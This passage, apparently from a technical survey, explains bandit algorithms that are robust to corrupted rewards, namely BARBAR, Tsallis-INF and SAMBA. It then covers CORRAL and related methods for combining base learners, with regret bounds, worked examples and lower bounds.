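The planned number of pulls $n_i^m$ is $N_m$ times the probability $q_i$ of pulling the arm. Dividing $S_i$ by $n_i^m$ therefore makes $r_i^m$ an importance-weighted average, in which the observed rewards are divided by $q_i$, summed, and averaged over all $N_m$ rounds. As before, a weak adversary whose corruption in the epoch totals $C_m$ shifts the expected sum of these weighted rewards by at most $C_m$, and so shifts $r_i^m$ by at most $C_m/N_m$ on average.

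The learner may be unlucky and hit more of the false rewards than expected. The variance of this error is at most $q_iC_m$ before the division by $n_i^m$, and Freedman's inequality turns it into at most another $C_m/N_m$ plus a chance term. With λ as above, all the chance terms together are at most $\hat\Delta_i^{m-1}/16$. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm in every epoch therefore satisfies

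$$|r_i^m-\mu_i|\le\frac{2C_m}{N_m}+\frac{\hat\Delta_i^{m-1}}{16}.$$

The corruption term is the same for rare and frequent arms.

### Two epochs of BARBAR

Suppose two arms have means of 0.9 and 0.1, T is a million and δ is 0.01. Then λ is about 10,600. BARBAR schedules λ pulls of each arm for epoch 1, which lasts about 21,200 rounds. An adversary uses 2,000 units of corruption in this epoch to turn ones from the better arm into zeros. The learner pulls the better arm in about half of these rounds, so that arm's estimated mean falls by 2,000/21,200 = 0.094, from 0.9 to 0.806. Ignoring chance errors, $r_*$ is 0.806 − 1/16 = 0.743. The estimated gap is 0.643 for the worse arm and 0.5, the minimum, for the better arm.

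For epoch 2, BARBAR schedules λ/0.5² ≈ 42,500 pulls of the better arm and λ/0.643² ≈ 25,700 of the worse one. Without corruption, it would have scheduled 19,500 pulls of the worse arm, so the attack adds about 6,100 pulls of that arm and a regret of 4,900.

If the adversary uses another 2,000 units of corruption in epoch 2, the effect is much smaller. The epoch lasts about 68,100 rounds, so the better arm's estimate falls by only 0.029. The estimated gap of the worse arm is 0.739, and BARBAR schedules 19,400 pulls of it for epoch 3, compared with 18,000 without the second attack. The damage from the first attack has disappeared because BARBAR has discarded the data from epoch 1.

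### Where KC and the squared logarithm come from

If an arm's gap Δ is large compared with the error that corruption has caused by the end of an epoch, the estimate of the gap is correct up to a constant factor. The algorithm then pulls the arm order λ/Δ² times in the next epoch, which adds regret of order λ/Δ. There are at most log₂ T epochs, and λ is of order log(KT) when δ = 1/T, so each such arm contributes regret of order log²(KT)/Δ.

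If the gap is smaller than a multiple of $C_m/N_m$, the arm may look as good as the best one, and the next epoch may contain up to $\lambda4^m$ pulls of it. Each pull loses Δ, so the total loss is of order

$$\lambda 4^m\times\frac{C_m}{N_m}\le 4C_m,$$

because $N_m$ is at least $\lambda4^{m-1}$. Up to K arms can be in this position. Errors also affect later epochs through the correction of $\hat\Delta/16$, but their influence falls by a factor of 8 per epoch while the limit on pulls grows by a factor of 4, so the later effects add only a constant factor. Adding everything up gives an expected regret of order

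$$KC+\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log^2(KT)}{\Delta(a)}.$$

BARBAR can actually incur regret on the order of KC. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the best arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. In a late epoch, the learner pulls almost only the best arm. An adversary can set that arm's reward to 0 for the whole epoch, which uses a budget C about equal to the epoch's length. All arms then look equally good, and the learner pulls each of them about 4C times in the next epoch.

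The factor K disappears if the learner knows the smallest gap Δ. It can then limit every arm except the previous epoch's winner to λ/Δ² pulls, so at most one suboptimal arm can exceed that limit. Knowing the best arm's mean helps in the same way. The algorithm in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* needs neither value.

For arms with gaps of $\sqrt{K/T}$, the worst case without corruption, BARBAR keeps its regret near $\sqrt{KT}$ as long as $C$ is at most about $\sqrt{T/K}$. The race's bound for the same gaps is $K^{1.5}C\sqrt T$, which is $K$ times larger than $\sqrt{KT}$ even at $C = 1$.

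BARBAR's constants, however, make it slow to favor the better arm. With two arms whose mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, no corruption and a million rounds, it pulls both arms equally often for the first 446,000 rounds. If every estimate equals its expected value, its total regret is about 79,500, not far below the 100,000 from choosing at random.

### Tsallis-INF

Researchers also looked for algorithms that are optimal for both stochastic rewards and rewards set by an opponent. Some early algorithms started by assuming stochastic rewards, tested this assumption as they went, and switched permanently to a more cautious method if the test failed. A little corruption could trigger the switch. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) achieves the optimal rate in both settings with a single update rule and no test.

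Tsallis-INF is a follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm, like EXP3, and differs from it mainly in the penalty. It works with losses instead of rewards. Let $\hat L(a)$ be the sum of the importance-weighted loss estimates of arm a. In round t the learner chooses the probabilities that maximize

$$-\sum_a p(a)\,\hat L(a)+\frac{4}{\eta_t}\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)},\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

The sum of square roots is, up to constants, the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2. The solution is

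$$p(a)=\frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\hat L(a)-x)^2},$$

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Newton's method finds x in a few steps. The learner does not need to know T, C or the gaps.

In EXP3, the probability of an arm falls exponentially as its estimated loss grows. Here it falls only with the inverse square. An arm with gap Δ trails the best arm by about Δt after t rounds, so its probability is roughly

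$$\frac{4}{(4/t)\,(\Delta t)^2}=\frac{1}{\Delta^2t}.$$

Adding this up over T rounds gives about log T / Δ² pulls, which is the optimal order. For the two ads with a gap of 0.2, the worse ad's probability after 10,000 rounds is about 0.0023, or one round in 440, compared with about 6 × 10⁻⁸ under EXP3 with η = 0.0083. The learner therefore keeps checking an arm that looks bad, and can detect if early corruption distorted its estimate of that arm.

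### The self-bounding argument

The proof combines an upper and a lower bound on the same regret. Let R be the expected regret on the observed rewards and $p_t(a)$ the average probability of arm a in round t. The usual analysis of such algorithms gives, for any losses and up to smaller terms,

$$R\le c\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\ne a^*}\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}}$$

for a small constant c. The square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K, so the regret is always of order √(KT). The exact bound of Zimmert and Seldin is 4√(KT) + 1.

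For the lower bound, each pull of a worse arm loses Δ(a) on clean rewards, and the regret on observed rewards is lower by at most 2C, so

$$R\ge\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\ne a^*}\Delta(a)\,p_t(a)-2C.$$

Now write R as 2R − R, and apply the upper bound to 2R and the lower bound to −R:

$$R\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a\ne a^*}\Bigl(2c\sqrt{\frac{p_t(a)}{t}}-\Delta(a)\,p_t(a)\Bigr)+2C.$$

Each term in the large brackets is at most $c^2/(\Delta(a)\,t)$, whatever the probability is. Summing $1/t$ over the rounds gives about $\log T$, so the regret is at most about $c^2G+2C$, where $G=\sum_{a\ne a^*}\log T/\Delta(a)$. The argument does not require the learner to estimate the gaps or prove that it has identified the best arm.

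A weighted version improves the dependence on C. Writing R as (1 + θ)R − θR, with θ between 0 and 1, gives at most

$$\frac{c^2G}{\theta}+2\theta C.$$

If C is large compared with G, setting θ = c√(G/(2C)) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is 2c√(2CG). The regret on observed rewards is therefore of order

$$G+\sqrt{CG}.$$

For arms with means of 0.9 and 0.7 and a million rounds, the exact bound is about 400 without corruption and 1,700 with $C = 1{,}000$. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) in effect replaces $\log T$ in the corruption term with $\log\left(\frac{KT}{C\sum 1/\Delta}\right)$, which lowers the logarithm here from 13.8 to between 5 and 6.

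### From observed to clean rewards

The square root applies only to regret on the observed rewards. Ito notes that converting to clean rewards can add as much as 2C, which raises the bound in the example from 1,700 to 3,700. In general, √(CG) is at most (C + G)/2, so the regret on clean rewards is of order G + C. No algorithm can avoid a term of order C in that regret, and here the term is not multiplied by K or 1/Δ.

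The square-root bound is compatible with the earlier theorem of Lykouris and colleagues because the theorem concerns regret in a single run, while Zimmert and Seldin bound an average over runs. The theorem shows that every algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean rewards can, with constant probability, suffer regret of order C on observed rewards. In the example behind the theorem, a learner that notices the change quickly keeps its early gains and finishes with negative regret, and such runs can offset the bad ones in the average.

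Ito proves that the square root is nearly optimal for the average regret on observed rewards. His adversary does not reverse the order of the arms but shrinks the gap. For the first C/Δ rounds, it reduces the gap from Δ to

$$\Delta'=\sqrt{\frac{\Delta K}{C}},$$

which uses at most (C/Δ)(Δ − Δ′) ≤ C. This choice makes the number of rounds equal to K/Δ′², just about the time a learner needs to find the best of K arms with gap Δ′. Its regret by then is of order K/Δ′ = √(CK/Δ). With ten arms, a gap of 0.2 and C = 1,000, the adversary lowers the gap to 0.045 for 5,000 rounds. For equal gaps and long enough runs, the full lower bound is of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), so Tsallis-INF is within a factor of log T of it. The result covers four or more arms and a wider class of environments than corrupted stochastic rewards, but the attack itself is a corruption of the ordinary kind.

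When a constant share of the rewards is false, the guarantee on observed rewards grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if the corruption never reverses the ranking of the arms. An older algorithm, EXP3++, has polylogarithmic regret if the corruption reduces the gaps by at most half at every point in time. Zimmert and Seldin could not prove the same for Tsallis-INF and left it as an open problem.

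### More than one best arm

The proof above requires a unique best arm because an arm with a gap of zero has no negative term −Δp to cancel its square-root term. Zimmert and Seldin can remove one such arm from the upper bound, since its probability is 1 minus the sum of the others, but they can't remove two. Their experiments suggested that the restriction came from the proof, not the algorithm.

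*Parameter-Free Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms with Hybrid Data-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, 2021) confirmed this for the same algorithm. Ito's bound, as restated in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jin, Liu and Luo, 2023), contains two additional terms, D + K. D measures how far the expected observed losses of the equally good arms drift apart over the run. It is zero for clean stochastic rewards and at most C under corruption. With two equally good ads, the proven bound on observed rewards can therefore be linear in C again, although its order does not change on clean rewards.

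Jin and colleagues extend the result to other penalties, including the entropy used by EXP3. They give each arm its own learning rate, which depends on the learner's past probabilities of pulling that arm, and add a small penalty that keeps the probabilities from changing abruptly. With the EXP3 penalty and fixed gaps, the regret on clean rewards is of order log² T instead of log T, so the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2 still gives the best rates.

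### SAMBA

In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) object that Tsallis-INF has to solve an optimization problem in every round, to an accuracy that should increase with T. They analyse SAMBA, which Walton and Denisov designed for clean rewards and which needs only about K additions and multiplications per round. The practical difference may be small, since Tsallis-INF only has to solve for a single number in each round, and Newton's method finds it in a few steps.

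SAMBA stores only p(a), the current probability of pulling each arm a. The leader, l, is the most probable arm, and α is a fixed step size. If the learner pulls another arm a and observes reward r, it raises p(a) by αp(a)r. If it pulls the leader, it lowers every other p(a) by αp(a)²r/p(l). It then adjusts the leader's probability so that the total stays at 1. With α = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two ads, a click on the second ad raises the second ad's probability to 0.11, and a click on the first ad lowers the second ad's probability to 0.0989.

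On average, p(a) changes per round by

$$\alpha\,p(a)^2\,\bigl(\mu(a)-\mu(l)\bigr).$$

If the leader is the best arm, p(a) shrinks roughly like 1/(αΔt). Arm a is then pulled about log T / (αΔ) times, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the regret per arm is about log T / α.

SAMBA's step size must satisfy α < Δ/(μ* − Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap. If α is close to this limit, log T / α is of order log T / Δ. If α is too large, the algorithm may settle on the wrong arm. The learner can run SAMBA without knowing C, but must know a lower bound on Δ to choose α. Tsallis-INF does not require this bound.

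The next probabilities depend only on the current ones and on the latest pull and reward, so SAMBA has no store of old averages that corruption could spoil. While the best arm is not the leader, 1/p(a*) falls on average by an amount of order αΔ per round, provided α is safely below its limit. A corruption of size c can push it up by an amount of order αc, which takes order c/Δ rounds to undo. This is a rough account of the corruption term in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, whose bound on clean rewards is of order

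$$\frac{K\log T}{\Delta}+\frac C\Delta.$$

Liu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ is a constant. When the gap is 0.01, C/Δ is a hundred times C. They also report simulations in which SAMBA outperformed the existing algorithms they compared it with.

The table gives the order of each bound on clean rewards. The last column shows the bounds' values, ignoring constants, for two arms with a gap of 0.2, a million rounds and C = 1,000.

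| Algorithm | Corruption term | Term without corruption | Sum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer race | KC log(KT) ∑ 1/Δ | log T log(KT) ∑ 1/Δ | 146,000 |
| BARBAR | KC | log²(KT) ∑ 1/Δ | 3,100 |
| Tsallis-INF | C | log T ∑ 1/Δ | 1,100 |
| SAMBA | C/Δ | K log T / Δ | 5,100 |

BARBAR's figure is the most misleading because of the size of λ. Tsallis-INF has the best bound even with constants included, but that bound holds only on average over runs. The race and BARBAR also have guarantees that hold with high probability.

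### Why the adversary has to commit first

All these guarantees require that the adversary choose its corruption without knowing the algorithm's random draw. In the race, a false reward chosen in advance reaches a slow layer only by chance. But once the faster layers have dropped the better arm, any pull of that arm must come from a slower layer. A strong adversary, which sees the chosen arm before corrupting the reward, can save its whole budget for those rounds. A layer that acts once in C rounds may then receive all C units of corruption instead of about one.

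BARBAR's proof multiplies each change to an arm's reward by the probability that the learner pulls that arm, which is valid only if the change doesn't depend on which arm the learner draws. Otherwise the error in the arm's estimate can be $C_m/n_i^m$ instead of about $C_m/N_m$. In epoch 3 of the example, the learner plans about 19,400 pulls of the worse arm ($n_i^m$) out of 189,300 rounds ($N_m$). With 2,000 units of corruption, a weak adversary can raise that arm's estimate by about 0.01 on average, and a strong one by about 0.10.

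SAMBA raises the probability of pulling a trailing arm only when it pulls that arm and receives a reward. If the best arm is trailing, a strong adversary can keep it from recovering by changing those few rewards to zero, while a weak adversary would have to falsify the arm's reward in every round.

Tsallis-INF uses the same kind of estimates as EXP3, so a strong adversary can exploit its rare pulls in the same way. Ito notes that the usual formula for expected regret also fails when the observed losses depend on the arm drawn.

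## CORRAL: combining base learners without starving the slow ones

An operator who doesn't know the corruption level C could run several bandit algorithms at once, each assuming a different value of C, with a master algorithm choosing which one acts in each round. The same approach suits any problem where the best algorithm isn't known in advance. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) introduced a master called CORRAL for this purpose.

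In each round, each of M base learners proposes an arm. The master follows one proposal and observes only that arm's reward. The master's regret should be at most R times a factor that depends only on M, where R is the regret that the base learner best suited to the environment would have if it ran alone.

### Starvation

Running EXP3 with the base learners as its arms does not guarantee this, because EXP3's regret bound compares the master with what a base learner's proposals would have earned in that particular run. A base learner that rarely acts learns slowly, so its proposals may be much worse than if it had run alone.

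Suppose learner A always pulls an arm with a mean reward of 0.5. Learner B is a copy of SE-WR that chooses between two other arms, with means of 0.8 and 0, and assumes a corruption level of 3,500. B needs about 20,000 turns to drop the worse arm, and it averages 0.4 per turn until then and 0.8 afterwards. If B runs alone for a million rounds, its regret is about 8,000.

With EXP3 as the master, B at first looks worse than A by 0.1 per round, so the probability of choosing B falls exponentially. If every estimate equals its expected value, the master chooses B only about 8,300 times in the whole run, and B never drops the worthless arm. The master follows A almost all the time and has a regret of about 300,000.

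A simple remedy is to give every base learner at least a small probability p in each round. These forced choices can add up to MpT to the regret. A base learner that would have regret of order √T if run alone now acts in at least about pT rounds, with regret of order √(pT) in those rounds. But EXP3's guarantee refers to the base learner's proposals in all T rounds, whose regret is about 1/p times as large, or √(T/p). The sum of MpT and √(T/p) is smallest when p is about $T^{-1/3}$, which makes it of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Maillard and Munos obtained the $T^{2/3}$ rate in 2011, and whether √T was possible remained a major open problem.

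### No master works for every base learner

Agarwal and colleagues prove that there are base learners that no method can combine successfully. Their example has four arms whose rewards are fixed numbers. In one world, arms 1 and 2 have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and arms 3 and 4 have rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, with the order within each pair unknown. In the other world, arms 3 and 4 are the better pair.

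Learner 1 uses only arms 1 and 2. It pulls arm 1 in the first round, learns from the reward which of the two is better, and pulls that arm from then on. If it receives no valid reward in the first round, it chooses between the two at random for the rest of the run. Learner 2 does the same with arms 3 and 4. When run alone, each learner has constant regret in the world where its pair is the better one.

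A master can follow only one learner in the first round. If the two worlds are equally likely, it follows the wrong learner with probability 1/2, and then has no genuine reward to pass on to the right one. The right learner chooses at random from then on and loses 0.05 per round on average, while following the wrong learner would lose at least 0.2 per round. Every master therefore has an expected regret of at least T/40, averaged over the two worlds.

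### Stability

The example depends on a base learner that breaks down after one missing reward. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a base learner to cope with importance-weighted feedback. Suppose that the master follows the base learner with probability $p_t$ in round t and sends it importance-weighted losses. Let ρ be the largest value of $1/p_t$ during the run. The base learner is (α, R)-stable if its regret is at most R on ordinary losses and at most

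$$\mathbb E[\rho^{\alpha}]\,R$$

on the weighted ones, however the master chooses the probabilities. A smaller α means that the base learner suffers less from being neglected.

Most reasonable algorithms achieve α = 1 if they divide the losses they receive by ρ. Many do better because the second moment of a weighted loss is at most ρ, although its largest possible square is ρ². EXP3 as a base learner shows the effect. The second term of its regret bound comes from the second moments, so weighting multiplies that term by at most ρ. With learning rate η′, the bound becomes

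$$\frac{\log K}{\eta'}+\frac{\eta'\rho KT}{2}.$$

With the best η′, this is √ρ times √(2KT log K), so α = 1/2. If the master follows EXP3 in one round out of a hundred, EXP3's regret bound grows by a factor of 10, compared with 100 if α were 1.

Slower algorithms can have a smaller α. Epoch-Greedy, in its simplest form, explores for $T_0$ rounds and then commits to the choice that looked best. Weighting raises its loss per round after exploration to order $\sqrt{\rho/T_0}$, so its total regret is of order $T_0+T\sqrt{\rho/T_0}$. The best $T_0$ is about $T^{2/3}\rho^{1/3}$, which gives α = 1/3 and R of order $T^{2/3}$.

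Choosing η′ or $T_0$ for a base learner requires knowing the range ρ. CORRAL solves this by restarting the learner with a larger assumed ρ whenever its probability of being chosen falls too low. For α = 1/2, the restarts multiply the bound by at most 3.4.

### One round of CORRAL

At the start, each base learner i has probability $p_i=\bar p_i=1/M$, learning rate $\eta_i=\eta$ and threshold $\rho_i=2M$. Each round then has five steps.

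1. Every base learner proposes an arm. The master draws a base learner using the probabilities $\bar p_i$, pulls the arm it proposed and observes the loss.
2. The master sends each base learner its importance-weighted loss, which is zero for all but the one it drew. Every base learner then updates.
3. The master uses the same numbers, $\hat\ell_i$, as estimates of the base learners' losses and computes new probabilities from
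$$\frac1{p_i^{\text{new}}}=\frac1{p_i}+\eta_i(\hat\ell_i-\lambda).$$
A one-dimensional search finds the λ that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
4. The master mixes in a little uniform exploration by setting $\bar p_i=(1-1/T)\,p_i+1/(TM)$.
5. If $1/\bar p_i$ exceeds the threshold $\rho_i$, the master raises the threshold to $2/\bar p_i$ and multiplies $\eta_i$ by $e^{1/\ln T}$. It also restarts the base learner with the new threshold as its assumed range.

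The update in step 3 comes from a penalty of −log p for each base learner, known as the log barrier. With this penalty, 1/p grows only linearly with a base learner's estimated loss, compared with quadratically in Tsallis-INF and exponentially in EXP3. Agarwal and colleagues chose the log barrier because it seemed to allow the most exploration of any known penalty with √T regret.

This makes a large difference for learners A and B. Suppose that η = √(M/T) ≈ 0.0014, B counts only the rounds in which it acts, and step 5 is omitted. B completes its 20,000 turns after about 173,000 rounds, when its probability is still about 4 percent. It then begins to earn 0.8 and overtakes A about 58,000 rounds later. The total regret is about 73,000, compared with 300,000 when EXP3 is the master.

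Step 5 is the rule that Lee and colleagues later applied to single arms. Here it helps the probability of a rarely chosen base learner recover faster if that learner starts to do well. For a million rounds, each increase raises the learning rate by only about 7.5 percent. The mixing in step 4 keeps 1/p below TM, which limits the number of increases to about 20, so no learning rate reaches five times its initial value.

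### A few rounds with two base learners

Let T = 10,000 and η = 0.2. This η is much larger than a sensible choice, but it makes the changes visible. Both base learners start with probability 0.5 and a threshold of 4. The mixing in step 4 is too small to matter here.

In round 1, the master draws learner 2 and observes a loss of 1. The estimated losses are 0 for learner 1 and 1/0.5 = 2 for learner 2. Step 3 gives 1/p = 2 − 0.2λ for learner 1 and 2.4 − 0.2λ for learner 2. The probabilities add up to 1 when λ is about 0.90, so the new probabilities are about 0.55 for learner 1 and 0.45 for learner 2.

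In round 2, the master draws learner 2 again and observes another loss of 1. Since learner 2 now has a lower probability, its estimated loss is 2.22, and the probabilities move to 0.60 and 0.40. In round 3, the master draws learner 1 and observes a loss of 1. Learner 1's estimated loss is 1.66, and the probabilities move back to 0.56 and 0.44. A loss of 0 would have left them at 0.60 and 0.40.

Suppose learner 2's probability later falls to 0.24. Then 1/p is 4.17, which exceeds the threshold of 4, so the master raises the threshold to 8.33, increases learner 2's learning rate from 0.2 to 0.223, and restarts the learner.

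### The regret bound term by term

The analysis splits the master's regret into two parts. One part compares the master with the proposals of base learner i, and the other compares those proposals with the best arm. Let ρ be the final threshold of base learner i. Up to logarithmic factors, and averaging over ρ, the total is at most of order

$$\frac M\eta+T\eta-\frac\rho\eta+\rho^{\alpha}R.$$

The term M/η comes from the log barrier. To favour one base learner, the master must push the probabilities of the others close to zero, and the barrier adds a penalty of up to ln T/η for each of them. The corresponding term for EXP3 is only log M/η.

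The term Tη comes from random error in the estimated losses. The log barrier multiplies the square of each estimate by p², which cancels the 1/p² in that square. Each round therefore adds at most order η, however rarely CORRAL picks the base learner.

The negative term comes from step 5. Whenever a learning rate changes, the analysis adds about 1/p times the change in 1/η. Raising η lowers 1/η, so this contribution is negative, and its magnitude is largest when p is smallest. With constants included, the term is −ρ/(40η ln T). It reflects that a base learner ends up with a low probability only if others have outperformed it, so the master is already doing better than that learner's proposals.

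The last term is the extra regret from starvation, and it follows directly from stability. The last two terms both contain ρ but have opposite signs, so the negative one can offset the positive one. If α = 1, both are proportional to ρ, and the offset is complete when η is at most 1/(40R ln T). The regret is then of order √(MT) + MR, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the learning rate depends on R

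If α is below 1, the negative term outweighs the starvation cost once ρ is large enough. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative of $\rho^\alpha R-\rho/\eta$ to zero gives $\rho=(\alpha\eta R)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, and at that point the two terms together are of order

$$R^{\frac1{1-\alpha}}\,\eta^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

For α = 1/2 this is ηR², and the whole bound becomes

$$\frac M\eta+T\eta+\eta R^2.$$

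If R is at least √T, the best η is about √M/R, and the regret is of order √M R. To choose this η, the operator must know the best base learner's regret in advance. The table shows what happens otherwise, for two base learners and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| η is best for | Bound if R = 1,000 | Bound if R = 5,000 | Bound if R = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1,000 | 4,000 | 28,000 | 403,000 |
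| R = 5,000 | 7,800 | 14,400 | 118,000 |
| R = 20,000 | 28,500 | 30,200 | 56,600 |

A high learning rate makes the master drop a base learner with large R too quickly, while a low one makes it slow to settle on a base learner with small R.

An operator can still choose η for the base learner that matters most and accept a weaker guarantee for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues do this for contextual bandits, where the learner sees side information (the context) before each choice. One of their base learners has R of order √T but runs slowly, so it searches a small set of policies (rules that map each context to an arm). The other, Epoch-Greedy, runs much faster and can search a larger set. With η of order 1/√T, the master's regret is of order √T against the smaller set and $T^{3/4}$ against the larger one, where Epoch-Greedy alone would achieve $T^{2/3}$.

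The constants in the proof are large. For two base learners with α = 1/2 and R = 1,000, they give a regret bound above 400,000 for a million rounds, even with the best η. The theorem establishes how the regret grows, but it gives little information about the regret in runs of this length.

### A wrapper for ordinary stochastic algorithms

Step 2 of CORRAL causes difficulties for algorithms such as UCB, whose confidence intervals assume rewards of a fixed range. Each such algorithm would need newly derived intervals. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a wrapper that gives the base learner the original rewards and leaves its code unchanged.

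Each time the master selects a wrapped base learner, the learner acts twice. In the first step, it chooses an arm as usual and updates on the reward. In the second, it randomly picks one of its turns so far and replays the policy it used then. The wrapper passes only the second reward to the master. Between selections, the base learner does not change.

The replay makes a base learner's performance predictable. If its regret after s turns is at most U(s), a policy drawn at random from those turns has an expected regret of about U(s)/s, which falls as s grows. If U(s) = 10√s, the expected regret of a replay is about 0.1 after 10,000 turns and 0.05 after 40,000. The replays add only a logarithmic factor to the base learner's own regret.

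If the master selects the base learner with probability at least p, the learner gets at least about pT turns, and each of its policies stands for about 1/p rounds. Its proposals over the whole run therefore have regret of at most about

$$\frac1p\,U(pT).$$

For $U(s)=c\,s^a$, this equals $(1/p)^{1-a}\,cT^a$, so the wrapped learner behaves like a stable one with exponent 1 − a. As in the earlier examples, a = 1/2 gives an exponent of 1/2, and a = 2/3 gives 1/3.

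The method has two safeguards because the master receives only half of the rewards. The wrapper subtracts U(s)/s from each reward it reports. The master also drops a base learner if the rewards from the learner's first steps fall too far behind those from its replays, which is very unlikely if the bound U is correct.

Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret bounds with CORRAL and EXP3.P as masters, for any 1/2 ≤ a < 1. The table gives the order of these bounds for a fixed number of base learners, omitting logarithmic factors. The last two columns use a = 1/2 and a million rounds, so the best base learner alone would have a regret of 3,000 or 20,000.

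| Master | Regret | c = 3 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORRAL, c known | $c\,T^a$ | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| CORRAL, c unknown | $c^{1/a}\,T^a$ | 9,000 | 400,000 |
| EXP3.P, c known | $(cT)^{1/(2-a)}$ | 20,800 | 73,700 |
| EXP3.P, c unknown | $c\,T^{1/(2-a)}$ | 30,000 | 200,000 |

If the operator knows c, CORRAL matches the best base learner and EXP3.P does not. If c is unknown, CORRAL's bound in this example contains c², while EXP3.P's contains only c, so EXP3.P is better once c exceeds $T^{1/6}$, which is 10 here.

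Starvation does not worsen regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues consider rewards that are linear in d known features except for an error of at most ε. A suitable algorithm that knows ε has regret of order d√T + ε√d T, up to logarithmic factors. The second term's contribution to U(s) is proportional to s, so its contribution to (1/p)U(pT) is the same for every p. CORRAL can therefore combine base learners that assume ε = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and obtain a bound of the same order without knowing ε.

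Unlike the original CORRAL, the wrapper is proven to work only in stochastic environments, not adversarial ones. This is because a replayed policy does as well as it did the first time only if contexts and rewards still come from the same distributions.

### Larger sets of base learners

CORRAL's regret with M base learners contains a √(MT) term, so M must be small for the total to stay near √T. *Corralling a Larger Band of Bandits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the dependence on M to a logarithm under certain conditions. This makes it possible to combine as many as T base learners, one starting in each round, to track a best action that changes over time.

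One variant of CORRAL replaces the log barrier with the entropy penalty of EXP3, which reduces the M/η term in the regret bound to (log M)/η, where M is the number of base learners and η is the learning rate. It also updates every base learner in every round, using a loss estimate based on the arm pulled, whichever base learner proposed it. CORRAL's rising learning rates don't work with the entropy penalty, so the variant obtains the negative term in the regret bound by subtracting a bonus from each base learner's estimated loss.

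In their simplest example, the base learners are copies of EXP3 with learning rate η. If $a_j(n)$ is the probability that base learner j gives to arm n, and q(n) is the overall probability of pulling that arm, the bonus for base learner j is

$$\eta\sum_n\frac{a_j(n)}{q(n)}.$$

The bonus is large for a base learner that favours arms the master rarely pulls, and it cancels that learner's extra variance. The average of $a_j(n)$ over the base learners, using the master's weights, is q(n), so the average bonus is ηK per round. The total, ηKT, is no larger than a term already in EXP3's regret bound.

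Two papers from October 2026 still rely on the original design. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) uses a rising learning rate to cancel the growing regret of a base learner, in problems where one pull can also reveal the losses of other arms. *New Lower Bound and Upper Bounds on the Regret* (2026) uses CORRAL as a ready-made component for online sparse linear regression and comes within a factor of log T of the lower bound. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) instead uses a posterior distribution to select the base learner with the smallest estimated regret.

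### What no master can achieve

Even if one base learner has no regret, a master may have regret of order √T/log T. Pacchiano and colleagues prove this with two base learners. The first always pulls the best arm. The second sometimes pulls a worse one, but less and less often, so its expected reward in round t is lower by about 1/(√t log t). Round t provides information about which learner is better in proportion to the square of this difference, 1/(t log² t). The sum of these squares stays finite as T grows, so the master can never identify the better learner with certainty and follows the wrong one with probability at least 1/4 in every round. The differences add up to at least order √T/log T. A master that treats its base learners as black boxes therefore cannot in general preserve a regret of order log T / Δ.

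The second lower bound explains why CORRAL needs to know R. Suppose two base learners usually pull an arm that pays 1 and occasionally pull one that pays 0. Over a million rounds, the first makes this mistake in 0.1 percent of its turns and the second in 6.3 percent. To keep regret near the 1,000 that the first would have alone, the master can give the second no more than about 16,000 turns. But there may be a third arm that pays slightly more than 1, which the second learner would switch to only after 45,000 turns. If so, a master that limits it to 16,000 turns never discovers the better arm.

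*Open Problem* (2020) asked whether contextual bandits with nested sets of policies allow a better regret bound, one that depends on the size of only the smallest set containing the best policy. For a fixed number of arms, an algorithm that works with a single set has regret of order √(kT), where k is the logarithm of the number of policies in that set.

The answer is no, as Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, prove. If an algorithm's regret against a set with a single policy is at most of order s√T, its regret against a larger set must be at least of order

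$$\max\Bigl(s,\frac ks\Bigr)\sqrt T$$

in some environments. In the stochastic case, this exact trade-off applies to algorithms that choose a policy without looking at the context, but no algorithm of any kind can meet the goal set out in the open problem. For k = 100, an algorithm with regret √T against the single policy has regret of at least about 100√T against the larger set, instead of the ideal 10√T. It can reach 10√T there only by accepting 10√T against the single policy too. A relative of CORRAL with the penalty of Tsallis-INF achieves every point on this frontier up to logarithmic factors, so the R² in CORRAL's bound is not just a weakness of the algorithm.

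In the stochastic proof, a safe arm gives a known reward but no information. The other two arms reveal how every policy in the larger set would have done, but give slightly less reward on average. At most one of those policies is better than the safe arm. Marinov and Zimmert show that finding out whether such a policy exists takes about as many pulls of the two informative arms as identifying it, so the learner cannot run a quick test first. *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits* (2021) similarly shows that, with linear rewards, no algorithm can achieve the ideal rate at every unknown level of difficulty.

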